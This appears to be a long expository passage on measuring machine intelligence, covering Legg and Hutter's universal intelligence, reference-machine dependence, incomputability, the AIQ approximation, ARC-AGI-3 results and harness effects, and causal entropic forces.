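| A finite lifetime | The machine for scoring | All agents score the same |

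To prove the first result, suppose one environment has 99.9% of the weight and gives a reward of 0 forever after AIXI's first action, but 1 forever after any other first action. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while any agent that begins differently scores at least 0.999. No agent scores between those numbers, so the score depends almost entirely on the agent's first action.

The next two results use what Leike and Hutter call a dogmatic prior. For any computable policy π, such as doing nothing, this prior adds an environment that behaves exactly like the original weighted mixture of environments while the agent follows π, but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates. The prior gives this environment a weight of 1/2 and the original mixture a weight of ε/2.

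With ε = 0.1, the agent assigns a probability of 10/11, or about 0.91, to the punishing environment. This belief never weakens while the agent follows π, because both alternatives predict the same observations. Suppose a slot machine has two levers and π always pulls the left one, which the agent expects to pay 0.2 on average. Even if the right lever might pay 1 every time, the agent expects at most 1/11, or about 0.09, from trying it. It therefore keeps pulling the left lever and learns nothing about the right one. It will deviate from π only if the reward it expects from following π falls to about ε or below.

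Discounting makes rewards after some step k negligible, and a small enough ε keeps the agent following the chosen policy until then. For any computable policy, there is therefore a version of AIXI that performs almost identically in every environment. If the policy scores close to the minimum, so does that version of AIXI. Each version of AIXI also gets the highest possible score on its own machine, so any policy it imitates closely, even one that does nothing, must score almost as high there.

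The last result applies to agents whose rewards count only during their first m steps. When the agent has two possible actions, the machine reads m random bits at the start of each program, which determine at each step whether it swaps those actions. Every action then has the same mixture of effects, so none is better than any other. Leike and Hutter call this machine unnatural because it has no programs of m bits or fewer and has to be rebuilt if the agent's lifetime grows.

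These theorems mean that AIXI can score highly under one universal Turing machine and still perform badly under another. With a dogmatic prior, it might predict only every third bit of a sequence correctly, which is worse than random guessing. An AIXI that looks only one step ahead does succeed at predicting sequences, because later punishments don't affect its choices. Agents also avoid the problem if they consider only environments in which every mistake is reversible and their horizon keeps growing. But narrowing the class of environments is not enough by itself. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the dogmatic prior to classes that do not contain the mixture, by adding a punishing version of each environment and giving it much more weight than the original.

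In 2007, Legg and Hutter said that an advantage of universal intelligence is that it does not depend on any subjective criteria. In 2015, Leike and Hutter called it "entirely subjective". They are right about the full set of permitted machines. The scores might vary less among the machines that anyone would seriously propose, but the theorems do not cover that case.

### Why equal weights fail

Giving all environments the same weight would spare a tester the choice, but it is impossible for infinitely many environments, and for a finite number it can give every agent the same intelligence score. In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved this for optimisation with their no-free-lunch theorem, which shows that every search method performs equally well when averaged over all possible problems.

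In a game of two rounds, an agent goes left or right in each round, and a table drawn up in advance determines whether each choice scores 1 or 0. The table has four entries, so there are 16 possible games. One agent always goes left. Another, the learner, goes left first, then repeats its choice if it scored 1 and switches if it scored 0. Both agents average 1 point over all 16 games. The learner averages 1.25 in the four games whose second round has the same scores as the first, but 0.75 in the four whose second round reverses them.

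Hibbard proved a version of the theorem for agents. His environments are deterministic finite-state machines, and machines with the same number of states have equal weight. If no environment ever returns to an earlier state, every agent's score equals the plain average of the possible rewards. The proof pairs environments that differ only in the reward for one action in one state. The agent reaches that state at most once and behaves identically in both environments until then, so it cannot act differently in the one with the higher reward. Hibbard defends the condition on states by arguing that the second law of thermodynamics keeps the physical universe from ever repeating a state exactly.

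Legg and Hutter reply that the no-free-lunch theorem does not apply to universal intelligence, which doesn't use equal weights. This is correct, but if equal weights can make all agents score the same, any difference in their scores comes from favouring some environments over others. Hibbard concludes that a useful measure must favour environments in which the past helps to predict the future. Weighting by simplicity does this over long periods. For example, in a game of a thousand rounds, a table that repeats or reverses itself by a rule has a far shorter description than one without a pattern, and a good learner can exploit either rule.

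Hibbard nevertheless doubts that simple environments should count for more. He notes that Occam's razor favours short answers, but the programs in universal intelligence are the questions, and longer programs are harder questions. With infinitely many environments, the weights must shrink towards zero, so a finite number of environments always determines nearly all of the score. In a finite model, a tester could give complex environments more weight than simple ones. Lucky early moves in a few simple environments would then be less likely to outweigh good play in difficult ones.

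### Looking for a natural machine

Legg and Hutter suggest allowing only small reference machines, for example by limiting the Turing machine's number of states and symbols. This rules out machines with a million random bits inside, but it does not single out one machine, and counting states and symbols depends on describing machines as Turing machines. The online essay *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories* also recommends the simplest possible machine but prefers the lambda calculus, a different model of computation.

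Another option is to require short translators to and from some standard machine. Leike and Hutter object that this only moves the problem to the choice of the standard. A length limit may also let simple prejudices through, though it keeps out complicated ones. By Leike and Hutter's figures, with ε at 0.001, the machine behind the dogmatic prior needs only 10 extra bits to run the standard machine's programs. In the other direction, the translator's length depends mainly on the complexity of the standard machine, the policy and ε. Both translators could therefore be fairly short for a policy as simple as doing nothing.

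Müller tried to derive the weights from the machines themselves, using the idea that unnatural machines are hard to imitate. The altered machine with the million-bit string imitates the natural one after reading a single bit, while the natural machine needs about a million bits to imitate the altered one. So he considered a random walk among universal machines. After a universal machine reads one random bit, it treats the rest of its input as some other machine would. The walk moves to that machine and repeats the step, always staying among universal machines. If the walk settled into a stable pattern, the share of time spent at each machine would measure how natural it is, without anyone having to choose a standard.

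The walk doesn't settle into a stable pattern. Müller constructed an endless chain of machines, each of which almost always leads to the next, and a walk that enters the chain has at least a 28% chance of never coming back. Some restricted sets of machines do have a stable pattern, but so does every set that results from relabelling their outputs. Müller concludes that no method can remove the dependence completely, because somebody always has to decide which string stands for which object. His proof covers only his own random walk. He extends the conclusion to all methods with a persuasive but informal argument from the relabelling symmetry.

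According to *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026), any class of machines with good properties for prediction must exclude those that assign arbitrary weights, which partly answers the question of which machines are natural. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes settling the choice by convention. Everyone would agree on a "Schelling point" machine, an obvious common choice, and run programs in their preferred languages on it through interpreters. This would make published scores comparable, but it would not show that the resulting ranking was correct.

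### Weights from the world we live in

If mathematics doesn't determine the weights, they might be based on the physical world. Hibbard proposes writing environments in an ordinary programming language with numerical variables, and setting a minimum and a maximum program length. The minimum prevents the trick of giving one environment a one-bit program. The numerical variables shift the selection towards environments that resemble the physical world, where similar actions tend to have similar results. He presents this as a candidate rather than a solution, and holds that any definition of intelligence depends on intuitions people have developed by using their minds in the physical world.

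*Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories* goes further by starting with weights based on simplicity and updating them on a period of observations that fit a model of our universe. The essay argues that the more detailed the model is, the less the choice of machine used to measure simplicity matters. The update can remove environments that contradict known physics. But an environment could follow known physics until an agent departs from some policy and then stop all rewards. It would fit the same observations, so the update would not remove it, and the machine would still have to give such environments little weight from the start.

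A tester can also choose a list of tasks and their weights directly, as in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, and the average then depends on that choice. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) warn that an average alone changes arbitrarily with the sampling of tasks and does not distinguish a system that fails only on trivial tasks from one that fails only on the hardest. They propose ordering tasks by difficulty and measuring generality by how tightly a system's successes cluster on that scale, with tighter clusters scoring higher. On its own, this measure can score a weaker system above a stronger one. By their formula, a system that solves everything up to difficulty 1 and nothing beyond has a generality of about 3.5, while one that solves everything up to difficulty 10 has about 0.1. The measure can therefore only supplement the average, and someone must also choose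 the difficulty scale.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019) openly accepts a human standard. He distinguishes the tasks that anyone could practically tackle in our universe from the "any task at all" of the no-free-lunch theorem. He considers even the narrower range an unreasonable goal for AI, and restricts general intelligence to tasks within human experience. He also wants to control for prior knowledge. Test tasks should be new to both the system and its developers, and should presuppose only what humans know from birth or early childhood, such as that objects persist.

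This restriction is closely related to the choice of a reference machine. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* notes that any finite stock of background information can be hard-coded into a universal machine, and the result is still a universal machine. Anything with a short program on the chosen machine gets a high prior probability. When Chollet fixes the prior knowledge, he is in effect choosing a machine on which human concepts have short programs. This choice is clearly justified if the purpose is to compare AI systems with people, but it gives up Legg and Hutter's aim of a scale that favours no species. Chollet himself says that his kind of generality is limited.

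### Whether one scale can rank every kind of intelligence

All these repairs assume that a correct, or at least reasonable, weighting exists. Pluralists, as described by Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025) in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, reject this assumption. They hold that intelligence consists of many capacities, each tied to a particular body and environment, with no common standard for ranking them. On this view, any weighting in universal intelligence is a mistake, because adding up performance across environments assumes that the performances are comparable. Oldenburg and colleagues contrast pluralism with realism, which treats intelligence as a single universal capacity, but do not try to settle the dispute.

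A desert ant, for example, finds its way home across featureless ground by tracking the distance and direction it has travelled. This method works very well there but would fail in a forest full of obstacles, where landmarks are a better guide. Realists can say that ants and humans solve the same problem, planning a path under uncertainty, in different ways. Pluralists answer that researchers impose the category "path planning" from outside, and that the ant and the human face different problems.

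Legg and Hutter's definition doesn't depend on the outcome of that argument. Their formula requires only that each environment give rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, not that two agents work the same way internally. An ant that navigates well in the desert and badly in the forest has a high value in one environment and a low value in the other. The common scale is the weak point of this reply, because a value of 0.5 in two environments need not represent the same achievement. Rescaling the rewards in one environment would change the total just as changing its weight would.

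Defenders of weighting can also point out that people sometimes have to compare unlike agents. Someone who must choose one robot to send to an unknown place has to judge how likely each kind of terrain is, and a robot's weighted average is then the reward to expect from it. This is a good defence of weighting in general, but it makes the score relative to that person's expectations. Someone with different expectations could rank the robots differently without making an error.

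Pluralism also has a drawback, which Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge. If every strategy that succeeds in its own setting counts as intelligent, so does every species that has survived, and the word no longer distinguishes anything. A compromise would be to rank two agents only when their order is the same under every weighting in an agreed set. Agent c, which scores 0.8 in both environments, would then rank above an agent that scores 0.5 and 0.3, whatever the weights. The specialists a and b would remain unranked if the set included the weightings from both machines described earlier. But with all computable environments and all permitted weights, no two agents that perform differently could be ranked, so someone would still have to decide which environments or weightings to leave out.

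## Incomputability and the tests that approximate universal intelligence

Nobody can calculate an agent's universal intelligence exactly. The weights depend on Kolmogorov complexity, K, which no program can compute. The sum also has infinitely many terms, and each term contains an expected total reward over an interaction that may never end.

The infinite number of terms would be a mild problem on its own. The weights add up to at most 1, so the terms beyond some point contribute as little as a tester likes, though that point is hard to find without knowing K. The endless interaction is more serious. An environment can run a long search in the background and give a reward of 1 if the search ever succeeds. The agent's value is then 1 or 0, and no general method can determine which, because no program can determine for every other program whether it will ever finish (the halting problem). Discounting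 removes this difficulty. With a discount factor of 0.95, rewards after step 100 make up at most about 0.6% of the largest possible total, so a tester can stop there and know how large the error could be. Legg and Hutter's bound on total reward does not limit the error in this way, since an environment may give its entire reward at step one billion.

### Why no program can compute K

Suppose a program could compute K for every string. A second program could then go through all strings in order of length, compute K for each, and print the first one whose K is above one million. The second program contains the code for computing K, which might take 10,000 bits, plus a short loop and the number one million, which takes 20 bits, so it is far shorter than a million bits. But by the definition of K, no program of a million bits or fewer can print that string. This is a contradiction, so no program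 can compute K. If the code for K were longer, a larger number would lead to the same contradiction, because writing down a number n takes only about log₂ n bits.

A computer can still approach K from above by running all programs side by side, a few steps at a time, and recording the length of the shortest one that has printed the string so far. This length is an upper limit on K. It falls whenever a shorter program prints the string, and eventually it equals K. But nobody can be sure when this has happened, because a shorter program that is still running may yet print the string.

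An upper limit on K gives a lower limit on the weight 2^(−K). If rewards are never negative, leaving out environments and stopping early can also only lower the estimate. A tester with unlimited time could therefore approach a computable agent's score from below. However, Legg and Hutter's sum excludes programs that stop responding or give more than 1 in total reward, and no finite run can show that a program will never do either. The tester can avoid this problem by admitting environments that may end and by discounting the rewards. In the version that allows punishments, these errors can raise or lower the estimate.

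Lower bounds on two agents' scores are often not enough to rank them. Suppose the environments examined so far have a total weight of 0.6, and agent a has earned 0.30 in them and agent b 0.25. The remaining environments could add as much as 0.4 to either score, so b may still overtake a.

### How far AIXI is from computable

In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) worked out how incomputable the highest-scoring agent is, using limit computability as their standard. A quantity is limit computable if some program can keep producing estimates that converge on it, even if nobody can tell how close the latest estimate is. They argue that any ideal of a perfect agent should meet at least this standard, because otherwise it would be useless as a guide for practical research.

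AIXI is not computable on any reference machine. If it were, a program for an environment could contain a copy of it. The environment could give a reward of 0 as long as the agent did what AIXI would do, and a reward of 1 at every step once the agent did anything else. AIXI gives every computable environment some positive weight, so it gives this one a weight w. As the zeros accumulate, the reward AIXI expects from continuing as before eventually falls below w. But deviating has an expected reward of at least w, so AIXI should deviate, which contradicts the assumption that the environment contains a correct copy of it.

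AIXI in its original form is not even limit computable, for two reasons. First, it must resolve ties. If the values of two actions both begin 0.7312, increasingly accurate estimates will eventually separate them if they differ, but can never confirm that they are equal. An agent that accepts any action within a small margin ε of the best avoids this problem. Second, the original definition of value counts only rewards in histories that never end. If one action gives a reward of 1 and then ends the interaction, while another gives 0.01 and continues forever without further reward, this definition favours the second. Leike and Hutter replace it with one that counts every reward received, which favours the first, and prove that an agent within ε of the best on this definition is limit computable. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike adds that a version of the exploring agent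 BayesExp is also limit computable.

Most of this difficulty arises because the agent does not know its environment. If the agent knows its environment, knows that it will never end, and uses computable discounting, then a policy within ε of the best is computable. The calculation will finish, though it can be extremely slow.

### Charging for running time

A tester can replace K with a measure that a program can compute, usually one that counts running time as well as program length. The computer scientist Leonid Levin's measure, Kt, is the smallest value of l + log₂ t among all programs that produce the object, where l is the program's length in bits and t is the number of steps it takes. Doubling the running time therefore adds as much to this sum as lengthening the program by one bit.

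For example, a 20-bit program that runs for 2³⁰ steps, about a billion, has a Kt complexity of 20 + 30 = 50 bits, while a 40-bit program that runs for 32 steps has a Kt complexity of 40 + 5 = 45 bits. If weight depended only on program length, an environment produced by the shorter program would have about a million times the weight of the other. With Kt, the environment produced by the longer but faster program has 32 times the weight of the other.

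Kt is computable because it counts running time as well as program length, which bounds the search. A computer can try limits of 1, 2, 3 and more bits in turn, and at a limit of k bits run each program of l bits for 2^(k−l) steps. The first limit at which some program produces the object is its Kt. No program has to run indefinitely, so the halting problem does not arise. The search is still impractical for most objects, since at a limit of 50 bits it can take more than 5 × 10¹⁶ steps. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, give an example from the C-test, a 1998 test in which the task is to continue generated sequences. Finding the complexity of a single 15-symbol program for the test required running more than two trillion programs.

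Jürgen Schmidhuber's Speed Prior (2002) applies the same idea to prediction by giving high probability to whatever a computer can generate quickly. Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber write in *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) that the Speed Prior leads to a computable counterpart of AIXI, called AIS, that can predict expected reward to any desired accuracy in finite time. They suggest that Legg and Hutter's definition could be rewritten with the Speed Prior in the same way.

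Both cases lose the guarantee of the invariance theorem, which limits the effect of a change of reference machine on K to a constant. Running times can change by much more. Some simple machines need about t² steps to imitate t steps of another. Squaring the running time adds 20 bits to the penalty for a program that runs for 2²⁰ steps and 30 bits for one that runs for 2³⁰, so no constant bounds the change for all programs.

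Counting running time as part of an environment's complexity also lowers the weight of environments that are simple to describe but slow to run. A chess opponent that searches ten moves ahead has almost the same program as one that searches two moves ahead. But with about 30 legal moves in each position, each further move multiplies the running time by 30, which adds about 5 bits to the complexity. The deeper search therefore adds about 39 bits, so the stronger opponent has less than a hundred-billionth of the weaker one's weight. This might be acceptable if the real world were more likely to contain things that are quick to compute, but that is a further assumption, which does not follow from Occam's razor.

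### The Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient

Legg and Veness found a way to approximate Υ without calculating the complexity of any environment. If a computer generates a program by tossing a fair coin for each bit until the program is complete, a program of l bits comes up with probability 2^(−l). The sampling therefore already weights programs by length, and a plain average over them needs no further weighting. Every program for an environment adds to that environment's weight, although the shortest contributes most. The drawback is that the tester learns the length of one program for each sampled environment, but never the environment's complexity.

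They call the resulting score the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. Their reference machine runs BF, a minimal programming language with eight symbols for moving along a tape, changing the number in a cell, reading, writing and looping. They added an instruction that writes a random symbol, so that environments can involve chance. The test then proceeds as follows:

1. Generate a random program and delete pointless code, such as an increase followed immediately by a decrease. Discard the program if it never reads or never writes.
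2. In each cycle, put the agent's latest actions on the input tape and run the program. The first symbol it writes is the reward, on a scale from −100 to 100, and the next is the observation.
3. Discard the program if any cycle takes more than 1,000 steps.
4. Let the agent interact with the program for a fixed number of cycles and record the reward it collects.
5. Repeat the trial with every reward negated.
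6. Average the results over all the programs.

The step limit is a crude penalty on running time. A program keeps its full weight up to 1,000 steps per cycle and loses all of it beyond that. About 90% of programs stay within the limit. The negated rewards give an agent that acts at random an expected score of zero, and serve the same purpose as the mirror-image environments in Alexander and Hutter's later work.

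Halving the typical error of a sample average takes four times as many programs, so Legg and Veness used several methods to get more precision from each program. They grouped the programs by length and symbol patterns, and sampled more from groups whose scores varied widely. This increased speed about fourfold. It also reduced the share of sampled programs with ten symbols or fewer from almost 40% to 20%, which the calculation corrects for by weighting each group by its true probability. Running each program with both signs of reward also helped, though usually by a factor of less than 1.5.

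To compare two agents, they gave both the same programs, so that neither could benefit from an easier sample. If the two agents' scores have equal variance across programs and a correlation of 0.9, sharing programs cuts the variance of the difference between them to a tenth of what separate samples would give, so the tester needs only a tenth as many programs for the same precision.

They tested six agents. Random chooses its actions at random. Freq ignores its observations, keeps an average reward for each action and usually takes the action with the highest average. Q(0) is a standard learning algorithm that keeps a table of the long-run reward it expects from each action after each observation. Q(λ) also passes credit back to earlier steps, and HLQ(λ) adjusts its own learning rate. MC-AIXI is a practical approximation of AIXI that learns a limited model of its environment and plans by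 simulating random futures. In earlier work, a single version of MC-AIXI had learned to perform reasonably well in several mazes and games, including tic-tac-toe and Pac-Man.

In trials of 100,000 cycles, the scores rose in that order, from zero for Random to the highest for MC-AIXI. All except MC-AIXI faced 10,000 programs in each test, and the learning agents used the best settings that Legg and Veness could find. In shorter trials every learning agent scored lower. MC-AIXI lost its lead because its more complex model takes longer to learn, while the others kept their order. Legg and Hutter had ranked simple agents informally, without adding up the gains and losses, and these results provide some of the missing evidence.

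More planning consistently raised MC-AIXI's score. Learning from a longer stretch of its history seemed to stop helping at a depth of eight, but the margins of error were too wide to be certain.

A major worry was that the results would depend on the reference machine. Legg and Veness changed the number of symbols on the tape from 5 to 2, 10 and 20, used more cells for the observation, swapped the order of reward and observation, and raised the step limit. None of these changes qualitatively changed the results, though larger sets of actions and observations slowed learning. This is encouraging, but the variants all closely resemble one machine, and the theorems on badly chosen machines concern much larger changes. Legg and Veness call their result one data point, while noting that BF was the first and only machine they tried.

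The agreement with expectations is also limited evidence that AIQ measures intelligence, because the agents were mostly variations on reinforcement learning whose ranking was already fairly clear. A harder check is to include an agent whose intelligence is not in dispute, such as a person.

### People and a simple algorithm on the same tasks

In 2010, José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed a universal test meant to suit machines, animals, humans and even extraterrestrials. Like AIQ, it samples environments, and AIQ's zero baseline for random behaviour comes from their proposal. They wanted the test to be "anytime", meaning that a tester could stop it at any point and would get a more accurate score the longer it ran.

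In 2011 Javier Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and colleagues gave humans and a table-based Q-learning algorithm tasks of this general kind. As Legg and Veness describe the design, each environment had 3, 6 or 9 states, and randomly chosen connections determined where each action led. Reward and punishment moved through the states along a fixed, randomly chosen path. The researchers estimated each environment's complexity by compressing its description with gzip, a file-compression program. The compressed length is a usable upper estimate of K, although gzip misses most kinds of regularity.

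The humans did no better than the algorithm. Legg and Veness suspect this is because the environments' simple random structure suits algorithms better than people. This is plausible, since Q-learning only has to fill in a small table for nine states, and it forgets nothing. A person's knowledge of space, objects and other people's intentions doesn't help in a world where the connections are random.

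The result does not refute Legg and Hutter's formula, because the environments came from a small fixed class rather than from a universal machine, and Legg and Hutter had said that humans might not score especially well against some learning algorithms. But it is a serious problem for anyone who wants a practical test to match ordinary judgements of intelligence. Q-learning cannot hold a conversation or plan a journey, so a test that puts it level with people leaves out most of what people mean by intelligence. Testers can accept this result as a consequence of using a scale that does not favour humans, or they can choose environments in which human abilities matter.

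### Sampling games

Schaul and colleagues choose games as environments because games interest people. They define a game broadly, as a system of rules in which an agent's actions affect a measurable outcome and some outcomes are worth more than others. A tester would write games in a special description language and draw them at random, with shorter and faster games more likely. The complexity of a game is the length of its description plus the logarithm of its expected running time, as in Kt, but the description need not be the shortest one, which removes the search that makes Kt so slow to compute. The choice of language determines which games are likely to be drawn, so it has the same role as the choice of reference machine.

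Their proposal also accounts for the agent's thinking time, which the original formula ignores. It gives each agent a fixed time budget rather than dividing its reward by the time it uses. They argue that division would let a "hyperactive" agent get a high score from a tiny reward by acting randomly at enormous speed. They prefer that the game not wait for a decision and that a slow agent pass until it has made one, so an agent that needed a century per move would score badly.

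Within the budget, the agent first practises and then takes the test. It decides when to switch and cannot switch back. Only its average reward on the test counts. If every attempt counted, agents would have to play too cautiously to learn much. If improvement counted instead, an agent could raise its score by deliberately playing badly at the start. The game restarts at the switch, because otherwise an agent could wait until it was about to win before switching. An agent that reasons well but doesn't learn can skip practice, so very different designs can be compared on one scale.

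The time budget can vary. In successive rounds, a tester evaluates 2, 4, 8 and more games, half of them with a basic budget, a quarter with twice as much, and so on. Longer budgets are therefore rarer, as longer programs are, and the estimate keeps improving as the test continues.

### ARC-AGI-3 as a finite sample

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), a set of 135 small interactive games introduced in March 2026, is a current test that comes close to this idea. The foundation's co-founder François Chollet designed the benchmark, which continues his effort to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Designers wrote the games by hand instead of sampling them. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, can press a few keys or select a cell, and gets no explanation of the rules or the goal. The foundation published 25 games as a demonstration and keeps two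 sets of 55 private for testing.

The designers kept a game only if at least two of the ten people who tried it completed it on their first encounter. Random play had to fail almost always on levels after the introductory one. The games use no language or cultural symbols and presuppose only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. To keep the games distinct, the designers checked whether one program could solve two of them and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If so, the games were probably too similar. This check makes practical use of program length without any claim to have found the shortest program.

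The score depends on how many actions an agent takes compared with a typical successful human. For each level, the test divides the human's number of actions by the agent's and squares the result, with a cap on the credit for beating the human. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25% for the level. Official runs stop an agent at five times the human number, so a completed level earns at least 4%. Like Υ, the test does not penalize thinking, because it counts only actions that affect the game.

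Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15. An agent that matches the human on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. If it takes twice as many actions as the human on those levels, it scores 10%. The final score is the unweighted average over all games.

The semi-private test can be read as a version of the universal sum that gives each of 55 games a weight of 1/55 and every other environment a weight of zero. Within a game, the weights favour difficulty over simplicity, which Hibbard had pointed out is possible when the number of environments is finite. The choice of games also reverses the outcome of the 2011 experiment, in which humans did no better than a table of numbers. The foundation kept only games that people could solve, and the best AI model at launch scored 0.50%.

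That gap closed within months. ARC Prize's list of scores, *Results*, shows 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and 99.95% for GPT-6 in September. By November, GPT-6.2 had reached 100%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Systems that run offline on modest hardware have also improved. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes one that scored 75.56 on the ARC-AGI-3 competition's public leaderboard. The system tests guesses about a game's rules with short series of actions and records in files what it has confirmed or ruled out.

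The scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. The foundation's standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. A "provider adapter" also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The table compares each model's listed score with its score on the standard harness. The standard-harness scores come from ARC Prize for GPT-6 Astra and from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, for the others.

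| Model | Listed score | Standard harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100.00% | 70.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.95% | 62.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% | 49.8% |

The order changes with the harness. Of these four models, Claude Fable 5.2 has the third-highest listed score but comes first on the standard harness. The foundation prefers the standard harness for comparing models because it treats them all alike. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* points out that commercial developers adapt their harnesses to each model's features. In formal terms, an agent's actions may depend on its whole history, so a harness that discards part of the history changes the agent. Adding the adapter to GPT-6 Astra therefore produces a different agent with its own score, and neither score is a mistaken measurement of the other. The model named in a ranking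 is only part of what the test measured.

A perfect score also does not show how an agent would do elsewhere. ARC Prize does not claim that GPT-6 Astra has general intelligence, and notes that the games are deterministic, with fixed rules and goals, unlike most of the real world. Any finite test has a ceiling, and stops distinguishing between agents that reach it. The full universal sum has no such ceiling for computable agents. As in the proof that AIXI is incomputable, for every computable agent there is an environment that gives no reward until the agent departs from its own policy, so the agent always misses some reward. Because its tests are finite, ARC Prize has to keep writing harder ones. According to Faisal, it plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require an agent to come up with new ideas rather than apply known ones.

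## Causal path entropy and the force towards more possible futures

Universal intelligence and the tests that approximate it require someone to define success. In 2013, Wissner-Gross and Freer proposed a causal entropic force that uses no rewards or goals. It pushes a system towards states from which it can follow a wider variety of paths within a fixed time.

### From ordinary entropic forces to causal ones

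An entropic force arises because some states of a system can occur in more ways than others. Rubber, which consists of long chain molecules, is an example. A toy chain of ten links, each pointing left or right, can stretch fully to the right in only one way, but its two ends can meet in 252 ways. Random jostling therefore tends to bring the ends together, even though they don't attract each other. Physicists write the force as F = T∇S, where T is the temperature, S is the entropy, and the gradient ∇S gives the direction and rate of the steepest increase in entropy.

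Wissner-Gross and Freer apply the same formula to paths instead of arrangements. They consider every path x(t) that the system's positions and momenta could follow from the present, t = 0, up to a horizon τ. They group together all paths with the same starting state, so each present state X has its own group. Each path has a probability given that start, which takes into account everything the system's surroundings might do in the meantime. The causal path entropy of the state is the entropy of these probabilities:

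S_c(X, τ) = −k_B ∫ Pr(x(t)|x(0)) ln Pr(x(t)|x(0)) Dx(t).

The integral adds up the contributions of all paths. Boltzmann's constant, k_B, only sets the physical units, and leaving it out and using logarithms to base 2 gives a result in bits. The causal entropic force at the present state X₀ is then

F(X₀, τ) = T_c ∇S_c(X, τ).

Physicists had defined entropies of paths before, but causal path entropy, S_c, is new in grouping paths by their starting state. This makes S_c depend only on where the system is now, so its gradient can act as a force on the system.

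The formula's two free parameters are the "causal path temperature" T_c, which sets the strength of the force, and the horizon τ, which sets how far ahead the paths extend. The force vanishes if the dynamics are the same everywhere, because no state then has more varied futures than another. It also vanishes if the horizon shrinks to zero, because the paths have no time to diverge, or if the system and its surroundings are both deterministic, because each state then has exactly one path and an entropy of zero.

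### Path entropy on the five-by-five grid

The five-by-five grid is deterministic, so any randomness in the agent's path must come from its actions. Suppose the agent takes two steps, choosing each of its five actions with probability 1/5 at each step. A path is the sequence of cells it passes through. From the centre, all 25 sequences of two actions produce different paths, so the path entropy is log₂ 25 ≈ 4.64 bits.

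In the south-west corner, three of the five actions leave the agent where it is. It therefore stays with probability 3/5 and moves north or east with probability 1/5 each, which gives the first step an entropy of 1.37 bits. The second step has the same entropy if the agent is still in the corner (probability 3/5), and 1.92 bits if it has moved to an edge (probability 2/5). The total for the two steps is 1.37 + 0.6 × 1.37 + 0.4 × 1.92 ≈ 2.96 bits.

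| Starting cell | One step (bits) | Two steps (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Corner (1,1) | 1.37 | 2.96 |
| Edge, next to the corner (2,1) | 1.92 | 3.81 |
| Middle of an edge (3,1) | 1.92 | 3.92 |
| Inside, diagonal to the corner (2,2) | 2.32 | 4.48 |
| Inside, next to the centre (3,2) | 2.32 | 4.56 |
| Centre (3,3) | 2.32 | 4.64 |

On a grid, the counterpart of the force is the difference in entropy between neighbouring cells. It is large at the corner, where one step along the wall gains 0.85 bits, and small next to the centre, where the last step gains 0.08 bits. With a horizon of one step, the nine inner cells have equal entropy and there is no force among them, but with a horizon of two, the centre has the highest entropy of any cell. Lengthening the horizon strengthens the force only up to a point, because a random walker's position eventually becomes independent of its starting cell. Each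 further step then adds 1.98 bits on average, wherever the walker started.

In this example, there is no force in three cases, because every cell has the same path entropy. On an endless grid without walls, every cell has 4.64 bits. With no steps, every cell has zero. An agent that always moves north also has zero bits everywhere, because only one path is possible. Path entropy therefore describes a situation under an assumed source of randomness. Whether it can also rate the agent in that situation is a separate question.

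### Four simulations

Wissner-Gross and Freer simulated the force in four mechanical systems. Heat supplies the chance: a reservoir at temperature T_r gives the parts that feel the force small random kicks at regular intervals. Under these assumptions, the force on part j becomes

F_j(X₀, τ) = −(2T_c/T_r) ∫ f_j(0) Pr(x(t)|x(0)) ln Pr(x(t)|x(0)) Dx(t),

where f_j(0) is the first random kick. The force is thus an average of the possible first kicks, each weighted by the diversity of the paths that follow it. An agent could estimate it by simulating many random futures in a model of its world.

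In the simplest system, a particle in a box moved to the centre, the point farthest from the walls. Ordinary diffusion would also move the particle's average position towards the centre, but its most likely position would stay where it started.

The next system was a cart with a pole hanging from it. The force acted only on the cart, but the cart's motion swung the pole up and kept it upright. Wissner-Gross and Freer explain that an upright pole can reach any other angle with little energy. A spinning pole would also pass through many angles, but its angular momentum would vary less because it would keep turning in one direction.

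The other two simulations imitate tests of animal intelligence. In a tool-use puzzle, a large disk represents an animal, and a small disk represents an object inside a tube too narrow for the large disk to enter. A second small disk lies outside the tube. The large disk knocks the second disk into the tube, dislodging the object, which the large disk can then push around.

In a cooperation puzzle, two disks were in separate compartments, each with a handle attached to one end of a string. Pulling both ends at the same time brought an object within reach. The disks started at unequal distances, so they had to coordinate when they began to push. Although a separate force drove each disk, they first lined up and then pushed down on the handles together.

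These behaviours appeared only when the energy k_B T_c exceeded the typical energy of the system's dynamics, such as the energy needed to lift the pole, and the horizon exceeded the system's typical timescale, such as the time the pole takes to swing through a semicircle. Lifting a 100-gram weight by a metre takes about 1 joule, so T_c would have to exceed about 7 × 10²² kelvin, which is far hotter than the centre of any star. No ordinary heat bath would push a laboratory pendulum upright, so a motor and a controller would have to apply the force.

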